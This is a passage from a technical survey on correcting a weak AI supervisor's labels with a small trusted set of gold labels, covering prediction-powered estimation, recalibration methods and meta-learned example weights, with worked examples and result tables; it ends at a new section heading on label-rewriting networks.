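The expert can also correct for the errors without modeling them. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues average the weak labels over the pool and add the average difference between gold and weak labels on the trusted set. Survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator.

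If "correct" counts as 1 and "incorrect" as 0, the weak labels average 0.6 in the pool. On the trusted set, the gold labels average 0.5 and the weak labels 0.6, so the estimated share of correct answers is 0.6 + (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.5. Another random trusted sample might have a gold average of 0.52 and a weak average of 0.61. The estimate would then be 0.51 rather than 0.52, because a weak average above the pool's 0.6 indicates that the sample has slightly too many correct answers.

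The expected average of the weak labels is the same in a random sample as in the pool, so the two weak averages cancel in expectation. This leaves the expected average of the gold labels, which is the quantity the expert wants. The result holds wherever the weak model errs, including on subtle errors that nobody has noticed, but it depends on the random sampling. An expert who checked only easy answers would find no average difference between gold and weak labels, and would leave the estimate at 60%.

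The weak supervisor must also not have trained on the trusted labels, because it would then make unusually few errors on those examples. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, a 2025 paper on dividing up trusted labels, uses each one either to improve the supervisor or to correct it, but never both.

The standard error of the estimate is

√(variance of (gold − weak)/n + variance of weak/N),

where *n* is the number of gold labels and N the number of weak ones. This is √(0.19/400 + 0.24/19,600), or 0.022, compared with 0.025 for the gold labels alone. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so even an unlimited supply of weak labels would barely help.

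*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ on the weak labels:

gold average + λ × (weak average in the pool − weak average on the trusted set).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the weak labels, and setting λ = 1 applies the full correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The best λ is the covariance of the gold and weak labels divided by the variance of the weak labels, with a small adjustment for the finite pool. Here it is about 0.61, which reduces the standard error to 0.020, the same gain as stratifying the sample by weak label.

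*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of gold labels needed falls by roughly the squared correlation between gold and weak labels. In the running example, that is 37.5%, so the number needed would fall from 400 to 250.

The weak labels help much less where they are poor. These are the standard errors, in percentage points, for the share of correct answers in each half:

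| | Gold labels alone | Full correction | Tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Hard | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

On hard answers, the full correction is slightly worse than ignoring the weak labels.

Tuning also adds error, because the expert must estimate the best weight from the same scarce gold labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed labels, a tuned estimate beats n gold labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.24 with 20 gold labels and 0.05 with 400, far below the running example's correlation of 0.61. Using the same labels to choose the weight and compute the confidence interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Cross-fitting avoids this but needs a somewhat higher correlation to beat gold labels alone.

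### Training with the correction

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, apply the same idea to the training loss:

average loss on the weak labels in the pool + average over the trusted set of (loss on the gold label − loss on the weak label).

By the same cancellation, its expected value for any fixed student is the loss on true labels. It does not use a transition matrix. Pooling gold and weak labels does not guarantee this, however many examples there are.

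For 320 of the 400 trusted answers, the gold and weak labels agree, so the difference between their losses is zero. With the log loss, the difference for a wrongly passed answer is log(p/(1 − p)), the student's log-odds that the answer is correct. For a wrongly failed answer, it is minus that amount. The correction therefore pushes the student's predictions down on the 60 wrongly passed answers and up on the 20 wrongly failed ones. Fifty of the 60 are hard, and the student has to learn from those 50 not to copy the weak model's leniency on thousands of hard answers in the pool.

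A large student may instead memorize these 80 answers. It can lower the loss without limit by making its log-odds on them more extreme, while still copying the weak model on all other examples. Backward correction has the same weakness, and the remedy is again to use separate gold labels to decide when to stop training.

Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, adjust λ during training. They tested the method with weak supervisors that were inaccurate for one group. In one test, they trained a model to estimate ages from about 700 photographs with true ages and 16,500 with weak labels. The weak supervisor had learned from about 800 people over 30 and as few as ten younger ones. Pooling the labels without correction could give worse results than using the true ages alone, while students trained with the correction did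 better than with either approach.

The correction still leaves the training steps noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that the variance of an unbiased step of this kind can't fall below a floor proportional to 1/n, except in special cases, no matter how many weak labels there are. They therefore apply only part of the correction. With a very large pool, the best share to apply is

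B²/(B² + S/n),

where B is the bias of the weak labels and S/n is the variance of the best unbiased estimate.

For the share of correct answers, B is 0.1 and S is about 0.156. With 400 gold labels, the formula applies 96% of the correction. With 20, it applies 56%, which gives a typical error of 6.6 points, compared with 8.8 for the best unbiased estimate and 10 for the uncorrected weak labels. These figures assume that the expert knows the bias, but in practice the method has to estimate it from the gold labels.

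Frankel and colleagues trained the final layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on about 78,000 preference pairs, 5% of which had gold labels. Smaller reward models labeled the rest, and their mistakes were concentrated on particular styles of reply. The table gives the student's accuracy on held-out pairs, in percent:

| Weak supervisor | Its agreement with people | Gold only | Pooled | Unbiased correction | Partial correction |
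|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82 | 66 | 71 | 72 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74 | 66 | 68 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-2-large | 66 | 66 | 64 | 70 | 73 |
| Untrained | 50 | 66 | 55 | 66 | 71 |

Pooling hurt when the weak supervisor was poor, but the unbiased correction never did worse than gold-only training. Partial correction was best throughout, even in the last row, where the supervisor was untrained. Its labels carry no useful information about people's preferences, so in theory they should give no gain over gold-only training, yet the student gained 5 points. Some of the advantage in the other rows may therefore come from a side effect of the training procedure. Neither Frankel and colleagues nor Shoham and colleagues compared their methods with training on the weak labels first and then on the gold ones, which is simpler and was often the strongest of the basic approaches.

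## Recalibrating the weak supervisor's confidence

A student trained on soft labels learns from the weak supervisor's confidence. Suppose the weak model in the running example always outputs 95% confidence. Its soft label is then 0.95 for every answer it labels "correct" and 0.05 for every answer it labels "incorrect". But only 75% of its "correct" labels and 87.5% of its "incorrect" labels are right, so it is overconfident about both.

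With the log loss, each example pushes the student's log-odds with a force of *q* − *p*, where *q* is the soft label and *p* is the student's current probability. At *p* = 0.5, a soft label of 0.95 gives an upward force of 0.45 whether the answer is good or bad, so each of the 60 wrongly passed answers affects the student as much as each of the 180 rightly passed ones. If the soft labels were 0.90 for easy passed answers and 0.64 for hard ones, the forces would be 0.40 and 0.14, and the less reliable labels would have less influence.

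### Measuring calibration error

A supervisor is calibrated if 70% of the labels it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, estimate it by sorting examples into bins by confidence and computing

the sum over bins of (share of examples in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

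The weak model uses a single confidence level, so it fills one bin and has a calibration error of |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.15.

Most supervisors spread their confidence over many bins, which makes the estimate of calibration error unreliable when gold labels are few. Chance moves the observed accuracy in each bin up or down, and these deviations don't cancel because the estimate uses their absolute values, so even a perfectly calibrated supervisor gets a positive score. With 400 gold labels in ten equal bins and an accuracy near 80% in each, chance alone produces an apparent error of about 5 points. With the 60 labels reserved for selection, it produces about 13 points.

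Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated models with known calibration errors in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). With fewer than 500 examples, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points, and detecting an error of 2 points required more than 10,000 examples. Bins with equal numbers of examples gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. *V-ECE* (2026) proposes an estimate from held-out data that tends to be too low rather than too high. The expert can also compare recalibration methods without bins by using the log loss on held-out gold labels, which is lowest on average for the true probabilities.

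### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) found that neural networks were well calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks typically had calibration errors of 4 to 10 percentage points. They compared several ways to correct these errors by adjusting only the network's output, using labels held out from training.

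Temperature scaling divides the log-odds *z* by a single number *T*. A *T* above 1 moves every probability toward 50%. Platt scaling fits a slope *a* and an offset *b*, and replaces *z* with *az* + *b*. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the original confidence rises. The data determine the number and height of the steps, so isotonic regression can fit almost any increasing curve, but it can also fit noise.

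Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut one network's calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. A method with thousands of parameters raised the error to 25.5%. But they had between 872 and 25,000 labels for fitting, more than the expert has.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested much smaller numbers. Their model, Laya, reads a text and gives a probability for each of several options. They grouped its questions by type and number of options, then recalibrated each group separately:

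| Method | Quantities to fit | Labels per group for a comparably low error |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | about 20 |
| Isotonic regression | one per step | about 80 |

With 320 labels per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error. The questions were synthetic and a language model supplied the labels, so these numbers are only a rough guide. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) also recommends Platt scaling when data are scarce, because isotonic regression can overfit a small sample.

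### Recalibrating the running example

The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94. The expert needs a temperature of about 2.7 to lower the confidence in "correct" labels to 75%, and about 1.5 to lower the confidence in "incorrect" labels to 87.5%. The best single temperature is about 2.1, which gives 80% for both. Overall accuracy is also 80%, so the measured calibration error falls to zero, even though the confidence is 5 points too high for "correct" labels and 7.5 points too low for "incorrect" ones.

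Platt scaling can fit both a slope and an offset. With a slope of 0.52 and an offset of −0.42, soft labels of 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.75 and 0.125. The negative offset corrects for the weak model's bias toward positive labels. The offset has a standard error of about 0.14 with all 400 gold labels, but with 40 it would be about 0.45, which is larger than the offset.

The offset also moves the student's threshold for accepting an answer from one third to one half, as forward correction does. A single temperature leaves it at one third. Platt scaling and forward correction give the same threshold here because half of the answers in the pool are correct, but they give different probabilities. A student trained on the recalibrated labels gives plainly good answers only a 69% chance of being correct, because 0.75 is an average over all passed answers, including the bad ones. With forward correction,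 that probability could approach 100%.

Recalibrated confidence becomes inaccurate if the class balance changes. If the weak model's error rates stay the same, the expert can fix this for the earlier pool, in which only 20% of the answers are correct, by lowering the offset by 1.39. This is the difference in the log-odds of a correct answer between the two pools.

Temperature scaling can also fail when the distortion differs between classes. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested five models that predict which customers will leave a phone company. Temperature scaling failed for models trained with extra weight on one class, while isotonic regression worked best for four of the five models. Extra weight on one class tends to shift the log-odds in one direction, and temperature scaling cannot undo that shift because it has no offset term.

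### Calibration within groups

A supervisor can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident about some examples and underconfident about others, as Khan and Misri found with Laya. On questions with 12 options, its average confidence was 95% and its accuracy was 72%. On multiple-choice questions with three to five options, its confidence was 63% and its accuracy was 69%. These errors partly canceled, so the pooled calibration error was 0.073, while the average error within groups was 0.143. Using a single temperature raised the pooled error to 0.173 because the groups needed opposite corrections. Using a separate temperature for each group lowered the average error within groups to 0.073, or to 0.099 when the test questions came from a dataset left out of the fitting.

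The easy and hard answers in the running example also need different corrections. The table gives the soft labels that each method produces, and their log loss:

| Soft labels | Passed, easy | Passed, hard | Failed, easy | Failed, hard | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| One temperature | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Platt scaling | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.49 |
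| Platt scaling within each half | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement in log loss comes from the single temperature. Ordinary Platt scaling improves it by about 0.012 more, with a standard error of about 0.020 on 60 gold labels, so the selection set could not reliably show which method is better. But the small gain matters for training the student, because it comes from the offset that corrects for leniency.

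After ordinary Platt scaling, the student is still too lenient on hard answers and too strict on easy ones, and its thresholds are the same as under the overall transition matrix. Applying Platt scaling separately to the hard and easy halves moves both thresholds to 50%.

Multicalibration requires confidence to be accurate within every group on a chosen list, where the groups may overlap. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) defines it over every combination of a group and a confidence level. The error for each combination is the sum of the true label minus the soft label over its members, divided by the size of the whole dataset. The absolute value of every error must be within a chosen tolerance.

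After ordinary Platt scaling, the soft labels of the 140 hard answers that passed add up to 105, but 90 of those answers are correct. The calibration error for this group is (90 − 105)/400, or about −0.04. The easy answers that passed have an equal error in the other direction, so the overall calibration error is zero. Because the definition divides by the size of the whole dataset, a large error in a small group produces a small value. If soft labels are 30 points too high in a group that makes up 1% of the pool, the magnitude of the error is only 0.003.

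More groups require more gold labels. With ten groups, Platt scaling at 20 labels per group would use 200 of the 240 gold labels reserved for fitting, and isotonic regression at 80 per group would need 800. Futami and Ishida show how to estimate and reduce multicalibration error with weak labels instead, but their method requires knowing how those labels relate to the true ones. For an AI judge, finding that out would usually require gold labels.

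### What rescaling cannot add

Temperature scaling leaves the most likely class unchanged, so it can't correct any hard labels. Platt scaling can change the most likely class if the offset moves a probability across 50%. In the pool where only 20% of the answers are correct, Platt scaling would turn every weak label into "incorrect". That would raise the labels' accuracy from 74% to 80%, but they would no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

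The weak model gave all 240 passed answers the same confidence, so rescaling it cannot show which 60 are bad. Separating them requires other information, such as the answer's length or the weak model's internal states. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use such information to estimate the probability that each label is right.

### Calibrating a teacher before distillation

Most experiments on this question come from ordinary distillation, in which a student learns from the probabilities of a teacher that is usually larger and more accurate. *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration* (2021) tested a method close to what the expert would use. It fitted each teacher's temperature on a validation set, then trained students on the recalibrated probabilities. The teachers' calibration improved, and so did the accuracy of most students. The experiments used small image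 tasks with far more labels than the expert has.

In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of student with 17 teachers on CIFAR-100. The teacher's calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variation in student accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy explained 68% and 56%. Softening the teachers' probabilities with a temperature of 1.5 raised the student's accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 points in 10 of 11 teacher-student pairings and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other.

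It is less clear that better calibration caused these gains. Kim and colleagues used the same temperature for every teacher and did not fit it to held-out labels. They also tried a method that scales each class separately and needs a validation set. It improved all nine students in the comparison, by an average of 0.4 points, while the average gain with the fixed temperature was 0.5 points. In another pairing, the student gained about a point even though the teacher's calibration got worse by the measure used in the 17-teacher comparison. Softer labels may therefore help for other reasons, for example by making the student less prone to overconfidence.

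*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) gives further evidence that a teacher's probabilities matter apart from its accuracy. A Bayesian teacher accounts for uncertainty about its parameters. Students of such teachers were up to 3.2 points more accurate than students of ordinary ones. In the case with that largest gain, the Bayesian teacher itself was only 0.3 points more accurate than the ordinary one.

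Distillation often applies a temperature to the student as well as the teacher during training, which can undo the recalibration. If the same temperature divides both models' logits, a student that matches the teacher's softened probabilities will also match its original, overconfident ones when the temperature is removed. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) found that scaling only the teacher generally gave better-calibrated students than scaling both, and could also give more accurate ones.

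Direct tests in weak-to-strong training are hard to find. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured calibration in students from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, but did not recalibrate the supervisors. They prove that, with two classes, the calibration errors of student and supervisor can differ by at most

√(1 − e^(−D)),

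where D is the average divergence between their predictions. Even a divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of 14 points. A well-calibrated supervisor therefore guarantees a well-calibrated student only if the student imitates it very closely, which would also prevent the student from becoming much more accurate. When Yao and colleagues trained students for longer, both their accuracy and their calibration error moved toward the supervisor's.

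There may also be little miscalibration to correct in the standard weak-to-strong setup. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, perhaps because they had fine-tuned the supervisors on gold labels for the same task. An AI judge without such training could be much worse calibrated. The distillation results may not apply to that case, because the teachers were usually more accurate than their students, and Kim and colleagues also trained the students on the true label of every example.

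## Learning a weight for each weak example

The expert can change how much each weak label counts in training instead of correcting the loss with known error rates. A weight of 0 removes an example, so *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, treats data selection as an all-or-nothing version of reweighting. The expert can't set 19,600 weights by hand without knowing which labels are wrong, but can use the gold labels to test a set of weights, because good weights should produce a student that does well on the trusted set.

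Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, write this as two nested problems. Let wᵢ be the weight of weak example *i* and Lᵢ(θ) its loss for a student with parameters θ. The inner problem trains the student on the weighted examples:

θ*(w) = the θ that minimizes the sum of wᵢLᵢ(θ).

The outer problem chooses the weights:

w* = the w ≥ 0 that minimizes the average loss of θ*(w) on the trusted set.

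The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would reward the student for a high loss, which tends to make training unstable. An exact solution would require training a new student for every candidate set of weights. There are also 19,600 weights but only 240 gold labels reserved for fitting, so many different weightings could fit the trusted set, some only by chance.

### Choosing weights one step at a time

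Ren and colleagues avoid the nested training by choosing new weights at every training step. For a batch of weak examples, let gᵢ be the gradient of Lᵢ, and let G be the average gradient of the loss on the trusted examples. A trial step of size α with weights εᵢ would move the student from θ to

θ − α × the sum of εᵢgᵢ.

If the step is small, the trusted loss changes by about

−α × the sum of εᵢ(gᵢ · G),

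where gᵢ · G is the inner product of the two gradients. Increasing the weight of example *i* therefore lowers the trusted loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. The method starts every εᵢ at zero and takes one gradient step on them, which makes each εᵢ proportional to gᵢ · G. It then sets the negative values to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and uses them as weights for the student's real step.

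Suppose that the student has only two parameters, that the trusted gradient is (1, 0), and that the batch contains three weak examples:

| Gradient of the weak example | Inner product with (1, 0) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (−0.5, 0.6) | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0.2, −0.9) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The weighted gradient is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.3) + 0.2 × (0.2, −0.9) = (0.68, 0.06). The plain average of the three gradients is (0.17, 0), so the weighted step lowers the trusted loss about four times as fast. The third example gets little weight because its gradient is mostly perpendicular to the trusted gradient. Its label could still be right, for instance if the example is a kind of answer that the trusted set lacks.

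The inner product has a simple meaning for a student that trains only a final layer on fixed features *x*. With the log loss, the gradient for a weak example is (p − q)x, where *p* is the student's probability and *q* is the label. If yⱼ is the gold label of trusted answer *j*, then

gᵢ · G = the average over trusted answers of (pᵢ − qᵢ)(pⱼ − yⱼ)(xᵢ · xⱼ).

When the student outputs 0.5 for every answer, the method is a vote among similar trusted examples. Suppose a proof from the pool resembles four trusted proofs equally and no others, and three of the four are bad and one is good. If the weak label is "correct", each bad proof contributes −0.25 to the sum and the good one contributes +0.25, so the total is negative and the label gets no weight. If the weak label is "incorrect", the signs reverse and the label gets a positive weight.

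Ren and colleagues tested it on photographs with 40% of the labels corrupted. In one test the errors were spread over all classes, and the trusted set had 1,000 images. In the other, all the errors pointed to a single class, and the trusted set had ten images per class. These are the test accuracies, in percent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, spread errors | CIFAR-100, spread errors | CIFAR-10, errors to one class | CIFAR-100, errors to one class |
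|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted images only | 46.6 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Noisy images only | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Noisy, then trusted | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Learned weights | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

Random weights did almost as well as learned ones on CIFAR-10 when the errors were spread out. Most of the gain there probably came from making it harder for the network to memorize its training labels, which requires no gold labels. Random weights did much worse when the errors pointed to one class, so in that case the learned weights must have helped pick out the bad labels. Even then, stopping the first stage early and continuing on the trusted images reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, only 1.5 points less than the learned weights.

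The advantage of learned weights was largest with very few gold labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with learned weights fell by only about 2 points when the trusted set was cut to 15 images in total, and it did not improve with more than 100. Further training on the trusted images matched the learned weights at around 1,000 images, or 100 per class. In the running example, the expert has about 120 labels per class for fitting, so weighting may add little to weak-then-gold training.

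### Meta-Weight-Net

Ren's method computes the weights afresh for each batch and then forgets them. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Weight-Net*, instead learn a function that takes an example's loss and returns its weight. The function is a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units and an output between 0 and 1. It has 301 parameters, so the trusted set has far fewer quantities to determine. Each training step has three parts:

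1. Make a trial update of the student with the current weights.
2. Measure the trial student's loss on some trusted examples, and adjust the weight network to reduce it.
3. Go back to the original student and update it with the new weights.

In tests with wrong labels, the learned weight fell as the loss rose. This makes sense because early in training, wrong labels are usually harder for students to fit than right ones. When the labels were right but some classes were rare, the weight rose with the loss, which favored the rare classes. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with real label errors, the weight rose and then fell as the loss increased. With 7,000 trusted images, Shu and colleagues reached 73.7% accuracy on that dataset, compared with 68.9% for uncorrected training.

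A function of the loss alone gives the same weight to any two examples with the same loss, even if one is a hard answer with the right label and the other is mislabeled. It can also give a high weight to wrong labels. If the student has begun to copy the weak model's leniency, it has a low loss on proofs that the weak model wrongly passed, so a function that gives less weight to higher losses will give those labels a high weight. *CMW-Net* (2022) makes the weight depend on the class as well as the loss. *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (2024) computes the weight from the input, which would allow different weights for short answers and long proofs.

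That study also describes the trusted set as a target for generalization, because training examples that resemble it gain weight. Weights learned from easy answers may therefore help little with hard ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues note that earlier work on selecting and reweighting weak labels mostly dealt with a single kind of data rather than weak-to-strong training on unfamiliar data.

### Reducing the cost

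Ren and colleagues estimated that their method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning*, reported that such methods take three to seven times as long. Training Meta-Weight-Net on about 50,000 web images could take four days on four V100 graphics processors. More than 80% of the computing time was spent calculating how the trusted loss depends on the weight network. This calculation works backward through the trial update, layer by layer, and has to store the intermediate results, which takes a lot of memory for a large model.

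Xu and colleagues trained a small component to choose about four layers and ignored the others in this calculation. This cut the time per training step from 933 to 284 milliseconds. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise rose slightly, from 61.7% to 62.9%, perhaps because the estimate became less noisy. Each accuracy is the best test-set score at any point in training, so both are somewhat optimistic.

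Recent work with language models often learns one weight for each data source instead of one for each example, to save effort. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) fine-tunes GPT-2 on a clean set of instructions and a deliberately corrupted one. All the reweighting methods it tested did better than equal weights. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) sets up a similar problem for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Its validation set contains only preferred replies, so effective weights should favor the training group of preferred replies.

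*Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a second copy of the model on the weighted data alone, and penalizes the first copy if its training loss is higher than the second's. This avoids working backward through training and requires only ordinary gradient steps, but it requires two models. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) uses a small trusted validation set to weight each of several candidate responses to a question. For preference data, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) tries to do without any clean labels.

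The tests with a clean source and a corrupted one are easier than the expert's problem, in which good and bad labels come from the same weak model. Still, a few group weights could help in the running example. Without correction, the student accepts hard answers however unlikely they are to be correct. Suppose the expert gives each hard answer marked "correct" 3/7 of the weight of any other answer. When a hard answer has a 50% chance of being correct, the weak model passes it 70% of the time and fails it 30% of the time. Since 3/7 × 70% = 30%, the two labels get equal total weight, and the student's threshold for accepting hard answers moves to 50%, as it would with a separate transition matrix for hard answers. Removing the "correct" labels entirely would be a mistake, because the remaining labels on hard answers would all be "incorrect".

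### Why the weights stop working

In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and colleagues explain why weighting methods can start well and then fail. They analyze a simplified version in which every weak example has its own weight between 0 and 1. With squared error, the weight of example *i* changes roughly in proportion to

uᵢ × the sum over trusted examples of K(xᵢ, xⱼ)uⱼ,

where *u* is the student's prediction minus the label, and K measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. This has the same form as the vote described above. Training then goes through three phases:

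1. In the alignment phase, the student's predictions are still close to zero, so its errors mostly reflect the labels. The weights of correctly labeled examples rise to 1, and those of mislabeled examples fall to 0.
2. In the filtering phase, mislabeled examples stay at 0 while the student learns to fit the trusted set.
3. In the post-filtering phase, the student's errors on the trusted set are close to zero, and so is the sum that drives the weights. Small approximation errors now outweigh it, and mislabeled examples can regain weight.

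The log loss has the same problem. A trusted answer counts for 0.5 in the vote when the student gives the true class a 50% chance, but only 0.01 when the student gives it 99%. As the student fits the trusted set, the method therefore loses its ability to separate good labels from bad ones.

The theorem guarantees the first two phases, but it does not prove that bad labels must regain weight in the third. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights of the bad labels drifted slowly away from zero.

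The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. It covers very wide, fully connected networks with two classes, squared error, outputs that start at zero and a small learning rate. The step size for the weights must grow as the learning rate shrinks. Most importantly, the similarity K at the start of training must be positive for any two inputs of the same class and negative for any two inputs of different classes. Under that condition, a similarity vote among the trusted examples would already classify every input correctly, so the weak labels would be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues show that weaker versions of the condition can be enough, for example if it holds after subtracting a constant from every similarity. Still, the theorem is better at explaining the mechanism than at predicting results on hard tasks.

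Their remedy is to calculate the vote from the similarity of features, without using the student's errors on the trusted set. The method has four steps:

1. Take the features from the student's second-to-last layer and subtract their average over the trusted set.
2. For each weak example, compute its average similarity to the trusted examples of each class.
3. Subtract the second-highest of these averages from all the similarities, so that only the closest class keeps a positive average.
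4. Raise the example's weight if its weak label matches the trusted examples it resembles, and lower it otherwise.

The signal no longer disappears when the student fits the trusted set, and there is no trial update to work backward through. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 trusted images. These are the test accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset and noise | Uncorrected | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | Feature similarity |
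|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 87.0 | 85.8 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 78.2 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 85.0 | 77.8 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 58.7 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 42.5 | 46.5 | 58.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 42.7 | 45.3 | 53.4 | 73.2 |

By the last epoch, Meta-Weight-Net did worse than uncorrected training on CIFAR-10. Its best epoch was 4 to 12 points better than its last, but finding that epoch requires gold labels that weren't used to set the weights. The feature method beat both the best-epoch and last-epoch results throughout.

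Its advantage over other methods was smaller on real errors. With the worst of the human labels for CIFAR-10, it reached 85.6%, compared with 83.8% for the next best method. On Clothing1M, it reached 74.2%, compared with 73.3%. Most of the other methods use no gold labels, and the study did not compare the method with Gold Loss Correction or with further training on the 2,000 trusted images.

### Weights or a transition matrix

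Hendrycks and colleagues compared Gold Loss Correction with Ren's method in their paper's appendix. This table adds Ren's method to some of their earlier results with 5% of the images trusted. The figures are again percentage error rates averaged over all noise levels (the area under the error curve).

| Dataset and noise | Uncorrected | Learned weights | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 31.9 | 30.5 | 9.0 |
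| CIFAR-10, flips | 53.3 | 21.9 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 48.8 | 68.5 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100, flips | 62.1 | 67.2 | 27.1 |

The transition matrix outperformed the learned weights in every experiment, and on CIFAR-100 the learned weights did worse than no correction. But the simulated noise strongly favored the matrix. The researchers drew the wrong labels from a transition matrix, so the assumption that noise depends only on the class held exactly. When every label was flipped to a wrong one, an accurate matrix could still map the labels back to the correct classes, but a weighting method had no correct labels to keep.

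The learned weights may also have performed worse than they could have. Raising the trusted share from 5% to 25% increased their error on CIFAR-10 with label flips from 21.9% to 24.4%, although more trusted labels should have reduced it.

Shu and colleagues found much smaller differences between methods with 1,000 trusted images and more moderate noise. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, accuracy was 85.7% for Ren's method, 87.5% for Meta-Weight-Net and 88.9% for Gold Loss Correction. With 20% flipped, Meta-Weight-Net led Gold Loss Correction by 90.3% to 89.7%. Meta-Weight-Net also led under uniform noise, by 6 points on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels corrupted.

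Weights should do better than a matrix when errors vary within a class. For example, the weak model misses the subtle algebra slip 90% of the time, and even a separate matrix for hard answers did not correct the resulting labels. About 2,450 of the unchecked answers contain the slip, and 2,205 of them are wrongly labeled "correct". A weighting method could give those 2,205 labels a weight of zero if the student's features distinguish answers with the slip and the trusted set contains enough of them. About 30 of the 240 gold labels for fitting would be on such answers.

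The student would then learn about the slip from the 245 answers that the weak model marked "incorrect". Weighting can discard a wrong label but can't replace it, so the student would learn nothing from the other 2,205 answers, nine-tenths of the relevant examples. If the weak model had marked every answer with the slip "correct", no useful weak labels would remain. Methods that rewrite labels are meant to make such examples usable.

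A recent test on reward models suggests that the older weighting methods do not gain much from this flexibility. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated label errors whose probability depended on the individual reply, and kept 5% of the labels clean. Each model was scored by how much of the variation in the true labels it explained, where 1 is perfect and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated replies, uncorrected training scored −0.19, Meta-Weight-Net 0.06 and Gold Loss Correction 0.08. Meta-Weight-Net and Gold Loss Correction also scored about the same as each other on the other two datasets.

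CleanRM scored 0.34 on HelpSteer. It estimates two error rates for each reply by comparing the noisy data with the clean labels, then uses those rates for backward correction. When Pan and colleagues used a single rate for all replies instead, the score fell to 0.10. The simulated errors fit CleanRM's assumptions, just as the simulated flips fit those of Gold Loss Correction, so CleanRM's lead could be smaller on the errors of a real AI judge.

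## Training a model to rewrite weak labels

A correction network, or rewriter, replaces a weak label instead of weighting it. It takes an example and its weak label and outputs a better label, usually a soft one. The student then trains on this new label.

### Learning the difference from verified labels

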